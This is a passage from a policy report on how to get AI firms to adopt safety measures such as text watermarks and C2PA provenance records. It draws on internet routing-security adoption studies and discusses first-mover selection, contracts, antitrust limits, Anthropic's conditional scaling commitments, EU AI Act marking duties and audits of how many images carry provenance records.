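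The five content companies alone achieved about as much as no first movers. The big backbones carried two to nine times as much traffic as the content companies produced, and could equip thousands of stubs directly. Gill and colleagues also found that a fifth of providers would never adopt, because they faced no competition for their customers. At least a tenth could have a reason to switch the protection off for some destination.

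### Objections to the simulation

The network engineer Randy Bush attacked the study on a mailing list for network operators. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) argued that traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, so providers had historically tried to shed it rather than take it from rivals. He also disputed the assumption that providers prefer routes through their customers, since several of the largest had preferred routes through peers for decades. He thought operators would adopt for the sake of security, and that the main obstacle was that the certificates would give the regional address registries power over their routing.

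Goldberg (2011), replying with Schapira under the same title, said that the study assumed only that most providers earned some revenue from customer traffic, and that other motives, including security, could only help. They said they had run the simulation with the content companies producing up to half of all traffic, and had never claimed to predict what would happen. The reply is fair about the study's aims, but it does not settle whether extra traffic was worth having. If it was not, providers would never start competing for customers.

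An earlier simulation assumed the motive that Bush thought more realistic. In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006), each network adopted if doing so would protect enough of its traffic from diversion by a single malicious network. The required gain again represented the cost of adopting. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first, a full path-validation system spread to every network if the required gain was below 2.3 percentage points, and hardly spread at all if it was higher.

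Chan and colleagues defined a system's *adoptability* as the highest cost at which more than half of all networks eventually adopt it. Adoptability was much higher when the same 25 networks adopted first than when all US government networks or all US universities did, although those groups were about ten times as large. Two quite different assumptions about why networks adopt therefore favoured the same kind of first adopter.

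The study also suggested splitting an expensive measure into stages that each justify their own cost and make the next stage more worthwhile. If an attacker could read routing messages anywhere, checking the origin and one further step was almost as adoptable as checking the whole path. If the attacker saw only messages sent to its own network, checking the whole path was about ten times as adoptable as the weaker schemes. The thresholds are more useful for comparing systems than for forecasting, because they cannot be converted into money and the model assumed that every network needed the same gain to adopt.

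A more serious challenge to the 2011 advice came from two of its proponents. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) asked how much protection partial adoption would bring, whereas the earlier work had counted adopters. They assumed that origin validation was already universal and simulated an attacker that falsely claims a direct link to its victim. Even without path validation, at least 60% of networks on average still sent their traffic to the right place. To pass the origin check, the attacker has to add the victim to the end of its path, which makes the path one step longer and less attractive.

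How much path validation could add to that depended on how highly operators ranked it. In a survey of 100 operators, 10% would put security first, 20% would put it after cost, and 41% would put it after both cost and route length. The rest did not answer. With security ranked last, no set of adopters could raise the 60% by more than 15 percentage points. The 2011 proposal also ranked security last, using it only to break ties, which made adoption painless for providers but removed most of the protection.

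The choice of first adopters made things worse. Securing all 13 of the top backbones and their stubs, about a fifth of the Internet, improved protection of the secured networks by less than 0.2 points when networks did not rank security first in choosing routes. Most networks pay to reach a top backbone, so if an attacker offers them a false route through a customer or a peer, they abandon the signed route they already had for the cheaper one. Securing 13 large second-tier providers and their stubs, a slightly smaller group, gained about one point. Lychev and colleagues therefore recommended starting with the second tier. One point is still very little, but the comparison shows that the firms that attract the most followers may not be the ones whose adoption gives the most protection.

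### What network operators did

Path validation has hardly begun. APNIC reported in May 2025 that BGPsec had no production deployment eight years after it was standardised, and that no known hardware router supported it. Router Jockey's *ARIN CHI NOG 13 State of Routing Security*, a practitioner's account, also says nobody deployed it. Costs never became as low as the 2011 strategy required, so the strategy has not really been tested.

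Origin validation has spread widely but unevenly. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found that in February 2026 signed records confirmed 60.3% of routes using IPv4, the older and more common address type, but only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points had filtering that rejects invalid routes. By late July, records covered 67% of address blocks, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, citing figures from the provider Hurricane Electric.

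Operators gain more from signing than from filtering, which helps explain why filtering lags behind. Publishing a signed record takes little effort and protects the publisher's own addresses wherever other networks filter. Filtering can cut off legitimate traffic if someone else's record contains a mistake, so operators put it off.

A few large carriers have nevertheless made filtering effective. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, published by the North American operators' group NANOG, credits the reduced spread of invalid routes mainly to the top backbones that reject them. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) reports that when Angola Cables, a global carrier, apparently tightened its filtering for the newer IPv6 addresses, the number of invalid routes visible through it fell from about 200 to about 60 within a day, and later to between 4 and 20.

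Signing can spread quickly when a few organisations act for many, as happened in China. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that signed records covered 4% of the country's routes in April 2026 and 81% by July. The national registry published these records for the major providers, and a single record for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. Kentik also reports that invalid routes now rarely reach more than a third of the Internet.

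Huston argues that origin validation catches accidents but that a determined attacker can get round it by forging the path, so it barely counts as security by itself. His objection is strongest against a skilled attacker with a chosen target. The simulation by Lychev and colleagues suggests that even then the origin check makes a forged path less successful on average. The important difference for an advocate is that origin validation, unlike path validation, gave early adopters some benefit.

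A lighter check on paths, called ASPA, may become the next stage. A network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys from, which lets others spot implausible paths. During 2025, the number of networks with such a list rose from 87 to 556, about 0.5% of all networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Members of the Asia-Pacific registry became able to publish one in July (APNIC, 2026).

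### Ranking first movers for AI measures

The routing work suggests comparing candidates on three things:

- **Output covered.** How much AI-made or genuine material would carry a readable mark if this firm alone adopted?
- **Dependence.** How many others must connect to the firm, and could it adopt on their behalf, as providers did for stubs?
- **Private gain.** What would the firm get from adopting if nobody followed?

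The first two show how valuable a recruit would be, and the third affects how hard it will be to recruit. Suppose that a developer produces 30% of AI images, that adopting would cost it a net $6 million, and that nobody would follow it. An advocate who covered that cost would gain five percentage points of coverage per million dollars. Suppose also that a social platform produces no images, but there is a 50% chance that its promise to display provenance records would bring in developers with 40% of output. The expected gain is 20 points. If the platform's net cost is $2 million, the advocate would gain an expected ten points per million, so the platform is the better first choice.

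Only coverage that would not have happened otherwise should count when choosing which developers to recruit first. If the law will require a developer to adopt next year, paying it to start now adds only one year of coverage. Anthropic already marks its text worldwide, so recruiting it would add no coverage, though its example may help persuade others.

The table applies the three tests to five kinds of firm. No study has ranked AI firms this way. The order is an inference from the routing parallel, and the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

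| Candidate | Output covered | Who depends on it | Private gain | Text watermarks | Provenance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model developers | Much of all AI output | Apps built on their models | Legal compliance, tracing of copied models | First | Second |
| Cloud hosts | Output of the open-weight models they run | Small firms that rent those models | Low unless customers ask | Second | Fourth |
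| Social platforms | None of their own, but many files pass through | Publishers, advertisers and photographers | Uncertain | Later, as checkers | First |
| Browser makers | None | Almost every website | Low | Later, as checkers | Third |
| Camera makers | New genuine photographs | News agencies and photographers | A selling point for news buyers | Not relevant | Fifth |

For text watermarks, model developers should adopt first because they control how their models choose words. They can also watermark text for thousands of small apps that use their models, much as an internet provider equips its stub networks. Cloud hosts should come second because they can add watermarks for customers who rent open-weight models. Platforms and browsers become useful once they have detectors to run.

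For provenance records, a large social platform is most like an Internet backbone. It produces little itself but carries other people's files, and if it keeps and shows their records, signing becomes more worthwhile for everyone who posts there. Browsers could do the same across the web, but only with records that websites have kept. Camera makers are like the content companies in the 2011 simulation: they originate material, but what happens to it afterwards depends on others. They may still be the easiest to recruit, since a news agency might pay extra for a camera that signs its photographs.

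The 2013 results suggest that before settling on the biggest firm, advocates should ask what a candidate will do with a mark, as well as whether it will support one. A platform that keeps a record but hides it behind several clicks is like a network that considers security only after cost and distance. Its adoption would look impressive but change few decisions. A smaller news service or picture marketplace that rejects files with broken records might protect its users more.

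The parallel with routing is weakest for competition. In the routing simulation, providers that held out lost traffic, which pushed them to adopt. But a company that holds out on text watermarks may gain customers, so recruiting its largest rivals could give it more reason to stay out. Having others depend on an early adopter helps only if they want the measure or at least do not mind it. Publishers may want a platform to show where their pictures came from, but many users of a writing app would prefer that nobody could tell they had used AI.

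Candidates' influence can also overlap. If two platforms would each persuade the same developer, recruiting both brings in that developer only once. Gill and colleagues proved that finding the best set of first movers is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. But the AI industry is small enough for an advocate to compare the options directly. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the advocate can use a spreadsheet to estimate the coverage each would bring under several assumptions about who follows whom. A group that does well under most of these assumptions is a safer choice than one that ranks first under only one.

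## Choosing between side benefits, contracts and legal duties

An advocate who knows which firms to recruit first must still give them a reason to adopt the safety measure. A side benefit is something a firm gains from adopting the measure, regardless of what other firms do. An *all-or-none contract* binds each party only if every party, or a stated number of them, joins. A legal duty penalizes firms that don't adopt. Some developers have also made conditional commitments, which resemble contracts except that each firm writes its own.

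### Side benefits

A side benefit persuades a firm to adopt a measure only if it is worth more than what the firm would lose by adopting at that time. Where holding out is profitable, side benefits are better at starting adoption than at finishing it. In the earlier example of ten developers, the first to watermark its text loses 50 customers, so a side benefit worth 60 customers would persuade it. The same benefit would not persuade the last hold-out, which has gained 450 customers from its rivals and could lose them all by adopting.

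Rivals will even share information if each gains directly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Each company was protecting its own products, so none needed a public-spirited reason to take part.

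The weakness of relying on side benefits is that a firm can often get them without providing the public benefit. For example, a developer that watermarks text to trace copies of its model needs a detector for its own use, but gains nothing by giving one to schools. An advocate who offers a subsidy or certificate should therefore make it conditional on the part that outsiders need, such as an open detector.

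A large buyer can create a side benefit by making adoption a condition of purchase. Suppose a government department will buy only from developers that watermark their text. Its contract is worth $30 million in profit, and watermarking everything would cost a developer $20 million in lost customers. The developer gains $10 million by adopting, even if no rival follows. But if it can turn on the watermark for that department alone, it keeps its other customers too, and coverage rises only by the department's text. To prevent this, the buyer would have to require watermarks in all the developer's products. A platform that many firms need could set the same condition for the files or apps it accepts.

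### Contracts that take effect when enough firms sign

Oliver and colleagues calculated how an all-or-none contract would affect Jones, the homeowner in the earlier example. Jones's $10,000 alone raises the chance of saving the school by 1.56 percentage points, so Jones should risk the money only if the closure would cost Jones more than $10,000 ÷ 0.0156, or $641,026.

Now suppose a group of homeowners pledges $100,000, including Jones's share, and agrees that everyone gets their money back if anyone fails to pay by the deadline. The school is safe if Jones signs, and the fund dissolves otherwise. Signing is worthwhile for anyone with more than $10,000 at stake. If the pledges total only $80,000, the chance of success is 56%, and Jones needs a stake of more than $17,857 for signing to be worthwhile.

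With $30,000 at stake, Jones would expect to lose $9,532 by giving alone but to gain $6,800 under the $80,000 contract. The contract removes the risk of paying for an effort that others then abandon. Oliver and colleagues expected such a contract to matter less on a decelerating curve, where starting is easy.

Such a contract can rely on refundable contributions, an outside enforcer, or a high level of trust. Oliver and colleagues give the wildcat strike as an informal version, because workers who walk out can return to work if too few others join them. AI executives relied on trust when they signed an accord to police themselves after a White House meeting in September 2026. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding". Such a promise does little to assure a doubtful signatory that its rivals will comply.

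A developer cannot recover customers it has already lost, so a contract for watermarks should delay the start until enough firms have signed. Treaties often contain such a clause. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. This meant that no country had to cut its consumption under the treaty while most large users stayed out. The treaty took effect on time, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

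The earlier industry of five developers could use a similar clause. When developer D would join only at 10% coverage, adoption stopped at 5%, although no developer needed more than 40%. A contract that takes effect once developers producing two-thirds of output have signed would meet every developer's condition. But developer A produces 35% of output, so A could block the contract, because the other four produce only 65%, just short of two-thirds. If the requirement were lowered to 60%, the other four could bring the contract into effect without A.

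The economist Scott Barrett asked when countries will join a treaty that nobody can force them to keep. An invented example with ten firms shows the difficulty. Adopting a measure costs each firm $3 million, and each adopter gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of $1 million. If all ten adopt, each gains $7 million. A contract that requires all ten to adopt, and otherwise leaves everyone with nothing, prevents free-riding only if the other nine would really give up when one refuses. But those nine can still gain $6 million each by going ahead without the tenth. The tenth then gains $9 million, so it has good reason to refuse if it expects them to go ahead.

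Barrett concluded in 1994 that many countries will join a self-enforcing agreement only if it gains them little over acting alone. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by requiring its parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that these trade restrictions made staying out less attractive as more countries joined, while the minimum-participation clause helped countries pass the tipping point together.

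Suppose each adopter in the example refuses to deal with hold-outs, and each refusal costs a hold-out $500,000. A lone hold-out then gains $4.5 million but would gain $7 million by joining. Joining is better once five others have joined, so a contract that takes effect with six signatories should attract the remaining four.

The ozone case was easier than most, because the United States stood to gain from cutting the chemicals even if it acted alone. Governments can also restrict trade in ways that companies are not allowed to. If AI developers jointly refused to deal with a rival that left its text unmarked, they could break competition law.

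### Whether competitors may sign such a contract

American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output without examining the justification (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A joint pause in developing AI models could count as an agreement to limit output. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

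The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each firm decides for itself and high if the firms make a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each firm and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. The features that would make a pause hold, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

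In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating their pace would need an antitrust waiver. The claims are only allegations, but the suit shows that executives who publicly call for joint action can create legal risk before they sign anything.

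Whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety is disputed. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller is less suspicious, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety agreements and opposes a general exemption.

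An agreement on watermarks should be easier to defend than a pause, because it limits neither how much text developers sell nor when they release a model. It resembles an industry technical standard, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards. But a promise to stop selling unmarked text would take away a product that some customers want. An advocate would be safer asking firms to agree on a common format and a shared detector, and letting each firm decide where to use them. That would solve the problem of incompatible detectors, but dealing with hold-outs would require another measure.

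### Commitments that depend on competitors

A company can do without a joint agreement by announcing what it will do if others do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework for managing catastrophic risks along these lines. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

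The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety and delay its own work until it does.
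- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, able to double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could do more harm than good. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In that case, the value curve for pausing would begin below zero. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter to show how little appeals achieve when each firm doubts the others. The letter, which had tens of thousands of signatures, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

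Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because that finding would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They also think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. However, the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing omits that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act.

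Critics dispute how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund point out that it always had an escape clause. The first version of the clause applied only to an extreme emergency, and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a dangerous threshold. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the change, replied that the old text read as an unconditional policy, so making it conditional was a massive change.

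The escape clause and the new policy both tie Anthropic's conduct to that of its competitors, but they start from opposite defaults. If two developers have strong safeguards and each promises to keep them unless the other weakens its own, neither has a reason to move, so both stay strong. If both start with weak safeguards and each promises to strengthen them once the other has done so, both stay weak without either breaking its promise. Williams and Freund have a similar worry, that some of the 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks may treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

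The three commitments differ in how exposed they are to this problem. The first requires Anthropic to act alone when it is ahead. The third needs only one competitor to move. The second depends on all the relevant competitors, so if every firm had the same clause, it would never take effect unless some firm strengthened its safeguards for another reason. Anthropic also kept its existing protections without conditions, and later versions of its policy add that it remains free to pause. In one version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the three commitments do not cover. Such statements may reassure the public, but a rival cannot rely on them when deciding whether to pause.

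"Marginal-risk" clauses let a firm take more risk because its rivals do. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's AI Office told developers in July that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

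Firms rarely know much about their rivals' safeguards, so the outcome will often depend on who has to produce the evidence. Under the AI Office's approach, a firm that wants to relax its safeguards must show that rivals are behaving dangerously, so safeguards stay in place when the facts are unclear. Anthropic's second commitment applies only when the company has strong evidence that its rivals are safe, so the stronger safeguards remain optional without that evidence.

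An advocate can reduce the waiting by changing what triggers a conditional commitment. If each firm waits for others to finish adopting, somebody has to go first. Firms can avoid this by each publicly promising to start on a shared date once enough others have made the same promise. However, matching promises with a shared date look much like a contract, which raises the antitrust question again.

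### What marking and labelling laws require

A law avoids that difficulty, because firms that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead makes this point about a statutory pause, and it applies equally to watermarks. A law can also bind firms that would never sign a contract.

The main European rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which applied from 2 August 2026. Providers, the firms that supply AI systems, must put machine-readable marks on their output so that it can be detected as AI-made. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

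Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for obviously artistic or satirical work. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that Anthropic watermarks text that Claude has only proofread, which the law exempts, while a newspaper may publish an entirely AI-written article without a label if an editor takes responsibility for it. Readers may therefore see far fewer visible labels than the amount of machine-readable marking would suggest.

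Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that content in circulation before August needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Suppose leaving its text unmarked earned this developer an extra €20 million. It would then expect to lose money only if the chance of the maximum fine were above about 7%. Some firms may put the chance lower because authorities are still building their capacity to enforce the Act. A regulator may also impose much less than the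 maximum.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the legal duty, and signing it brings a side benefit. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance across the EU. Non-signatories must show that their own methods are adequate, and authorities in different countries will judge those methods separately, according to the European Commission. The Commission also told early signatories that it would focus enforcement on whether they followed the code.

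About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. A list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November had 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for organisations that use AI, so 56 had signed both. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Apple, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

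The legal duty applies whether or not a firm signs, so a missing signature does not prove that a firm is breaking the law. Adobe, for instance, has adopted the C2PA standard for provenance records. The growth of the list is also weak evidence of wider coverage, since many signatories are small consultancies and advertising agencies that produce little AI text. An assessor should investigate the large non-signatories.

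CEPA, a policy research centre, reports that China's rules on visible and hidden labels cover text as well as images, audio and video. The rules, in force since September 2025, also require online platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels. For text, a hidden label in the metadata is less demanding than a watermark embedded in the choice of words.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a detection tool and to embed disclosures in images, video and audio, but it does not cover text. An amendment that the governor signed in October 2025 moved its start to 2 August 2026. The amendment also requires large platforms to show provenance information from 2027, and cameras sold in the state to offer signed records from 2028. It bars sites that host AI models from knowingly offering ones that lack the required disclosures. Provenance records depend on platforms,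 camera makers and hosting sites as well as AI developers, so a rule for developers alone would miss several of the firms involved.

For text watermarks, the EU duty is the most demanding of the three. South Korea lets providers choose between watermarks and visible notices for most AI-made material, so a developer can comply there without marking the text itself.

### Whether a duty in one region spreads

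The Next Web presents Anthropic's worldwide marking as a case of European rules shaping products outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. One of Bradford's conditions for the effect is that a firm finds it impractical or too expensive to make separate versions for different markets. For example, car makers may build every car to the strictest standard because a second production line costs too much.

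Text watermarks meet that condition poorly. OpenAI already varies its default by region, and Anthropic may mark text worldwide only until it can vary its own. Image and video files may meet the condition better, since people share them across borders and a camera maker may prefer to sell one model everywhere.

The value of a regional duty also depends on where the reader's texts come from. Suppose that half of all text is AI-made, that a quarter of this AI text comes from users in the EU, that every developer marks only that quarter, and that detectors never make a mistake. An editor who receives submissions from around the world would still face a 43% chance that an unmarked text came from an AI. A school in Lyon whose pupils all use European accounts would face almost no such uncertainty, unless pupils connected through another country.

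Regional laws can still make adoption easier elsewhere. Once a developer has built a watermark and a detector for Europe, the main downside of extending them to other countries is losing the customers who object. An advocate outside the EU could then win adoption with a much smaller side benefit than was needed before August 2026.

### When firms comply in name only

A duty to mark output may produce marks that nobody can use. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) call this symbolic compliance. Lawmakers assume that watermarks survive editing and that outsiders can check them, but the laws set no measurable level of robustness. A firm can therefore gain a reputation for responsibility by announcing a weak watermark. A strong watermark with an open detector costs more and increases the risks of evasion, forgery and lost customers.

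To illustrate the point, they used Google's open-source SynthID-Text method to watermark a Gemma model's answers to five prompts, then had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each answer. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals but in none of the paraphrases or summaries. Five prompts are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the scores were close to the cut-off, so another setting might have given different results. The test does support the narrower claim that a firm could satisfy a vaguely worded law with a mark that ordinary rewriting removes.

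Nemecek and colleagues propose three additions to the legal duty. A public benchmark would test every watermark against the same set of edits and publish its rates of detection and false alarms. Independent auditors would check the systems in use without seeing secret keys or model internals. Regulators would then enforce the results. The benchmark matters most to an advocate choosing among these approaches, because contracts and laws both need a definition of a working watermark before a court or a rival can tell whether a firm has complied.

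The European code, which appeared after their paper, addresses some of this criticism. According to a co-chair whose remarks Uuk summarises, its drafters discussed with major providers how short a text can be before watermarking harms its quality, and set the limit at 200 tokens. Two task forces of signatories are also due to develop the technical details. But the firms that have to comply will have a large say in those details, and the Act's phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" leaves room for weak marks. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI supported the code but asked that its implementation reflect the limits of current techniques. That request is reasonable, because rewriting easily defeats text watermarks, but it also shows how a standard can end up requiring only what firms already do.

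### Matching the lever to the measure

The choice between side benefits, contracts and legal duties depends on how the measure's value changes as more developers adopt it, and on whether the remaining hold-outs are waiting for others or profiting from staying out. The table combines these two factors. Its entries follow from the reasoning above, and no study has compared the three options on AI developers.

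| Value curve | Hold-outs are waiting for others | Hold-outs profit from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, as when marks confirm that an item is AI-made | Free tools or another side benefit, starting with the firms that have the most output | A buyer's requirement that covers all of a firm's products, or a legal duty |
| Decelerating, as when a few large firms produce most of the output | Side benefits for the large firms; the last small ones may not be worth the effort | A legal duty for large firms only |
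| Accelerating, as when readers judge unmarked items and most items are AI-made | An all-or-none contract with a shared start date, based on share of output | A legal duty with a measurable standard and a fine larger than the profit from holding out |
| Step at full adoption, as when marks must stop determined deceivers | A contract that requires every capable developer, which gives each one a veto | A legal duty that also covers hosting companies; no lever reaches private copies of open-weight models |

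## Measuring real coverage of provenance records

A firm can join a coalition, sign a code of practice and obey the law without any viewer seeing a provenance record. An assessor therefore needs to distinguish adoption on paper (the number of firms that have promised to support the records) from coverage in use (the share of files whose record reaches a viewer). Auditors have tested images and video several times but have hardly tested audio.

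### How a record travels with one image

Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded street with an AI image generator, brightens it in an editing program and posts it on social media.

1. The generator attaches a signed record, called a *manifest*, which states that an AI model made the picture. Its hashes cover both the picture and the statements about it. The first consumer camera to attach such records to genuine photographs was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).
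2. The editing program adds an entry for the change in brightness, computes a new hash and signs with its own key. A program that does not support the standard leaves a record that no longer matches the picture, or no record at all.
3. The platform makes smaller copies of the picture for different screens. This usually discards the record, unless the platform takes care to copy it across.
4. The viewer's app puts a label on the picture, hides the label in a description that the viewer must open, or shows nothing.

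The signature covers less of the file than a viewer might assume. C2PA states that any modification breaks the link between file and record, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that the specification leaves an "exclusion range", parts of the file where changes go undetected. The critique calls for a check that covers the whole file, including other metadata. Without such a check, a valid record does not necessarily show that a caption stored with the picture is authentic.

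Some provenance records are also more reliable than others. C2PA froze an older list of trusted signers on 1 January 2026 and now encourages apps to distinguish records that rely on that list from records made by products that have passed its newer conformance programme. Many files carry only unsigned metadata, in formats such as Exif and IPTC. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, classes this metadata as non-secure because no signature protects it. An auditor who labels all of these files "has metadata" will overstate coverage.

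### Why firms add a watermark

Because records are easily lost, some generators also add a watermark. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, the watermark of its rival Google, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and on 31 July it extended the watermark to supported audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a watermark is more likely to survive resizing or a screenshot, while metadata can hold more information, such as who signed the file and how it changed.

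Adopting a rival's watermark makes both firms' marks more useful. A platform that checks for SynthID can find images from Google and OpenAI with one detector, so it has more reason to run the check. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's checker recognised SynthID in images from OpenAI and from Runway, another AI company. OpenAI's public checker did not recognise an image from Google's Gemini. OpenAI limited its tool to its own products at launch but aims to support checks across companies.

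This is a better outcome than the one for text, where each developer's detector reads only that developer's mark. OpenAI also had to change little, since it kept its C2PA records and added a second signal. An advocate may find it easier to persuade a firm to add a rival's standard than to replace its own.

### Where the chain loses most

Suppose that generators sign 90% of AI images, that platforms keep the record on 50% of the signed images they receive, and that apps display 40% of the records that platforms keep. Viewers then see a record for 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%, of AI images. The table shows the effect of raising one of these rates to 100% while the others stay the same.

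| Change | Signed | Kept | Displayed | Reaches viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Perfect signing | 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Perfect keeping | 90% | 100% | 40% | 36% |
| Perfect display | 90% | 50% | 100% | 45% |

Improving the link with the lowest share can raise coverage the most, so effort should go there. Getting every remaining generator to sign would add two percentage points, while getting every app to show the records it already receives would add 27. Cost could change this order, but only if getting apps to display records cost more than 13 times as much as getting generators to sign.

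Multiplying average rates from separate surveys can overstate how many provenance records reach viewers. Suppose two platforms receive equal numbers of signed images. One keeps every record but shows none, and the other removes every record but would show any that remained. On average, the platforms keep 50% of records and would show 50% of those they kept. Multiplying these rates suggests that 25% of records reach viewers, when none do. An auditor should therefore follow individual files from start to finish.

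If people download the images in the first example and repost them on a second platform like the first, the records have to survive another upload, and coverage of the reposted images falls from 18% to 9%. If every signed image also carried a watermark, and platforms could find it in 80% of the images whose records they had lost, they could identify 90% of signed images after the first upload instead of 50%. Coverage before any reposting would then rise from 18% to about 32%, even if apps still displayed provenance for only 40% of the images platforms could identify.

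A platform can also read a record at upload, label the post and then discard the record. People who see the post learn that the picture is AI-made, but anyone who downloads the picture gets a file without the record. Auditors therefore need to check for both a label on the post and a record in the downloaded copy.

### What image generators attach

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) is the most detailed audit of generators. Of 50 widely used AI image systems, 38% marked their images in a machine-readable way and 18% put a visible label on them. An earlier version, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), describes the method. The researchers asked each system for at least two images, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and watermarks for which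 they could find a public detector, and read the companies' documentation.

The results varied with the kind of system:

| Kind of system | Tested | With machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 |
| App that uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| App that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

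Even 38% overstates the use of provenance records, because only five of the 50 systems attached a signed C2PA record. The other 14 systems in that 38% relied on unsigned metadata, a watermark or both. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Of the nine systems with visible labels, five let users remove them, in some cases by paying.

On the other hand, the audit gave a small phone app the same weight as ChatGPT. The biggest companies were the most likely to mark their images, so the share of AI images that carried a mark was probably higher than 38%. The audit also predates the EU's requirement to mark AI output, and the researchers may have missed watermarks that companies did not disclose.

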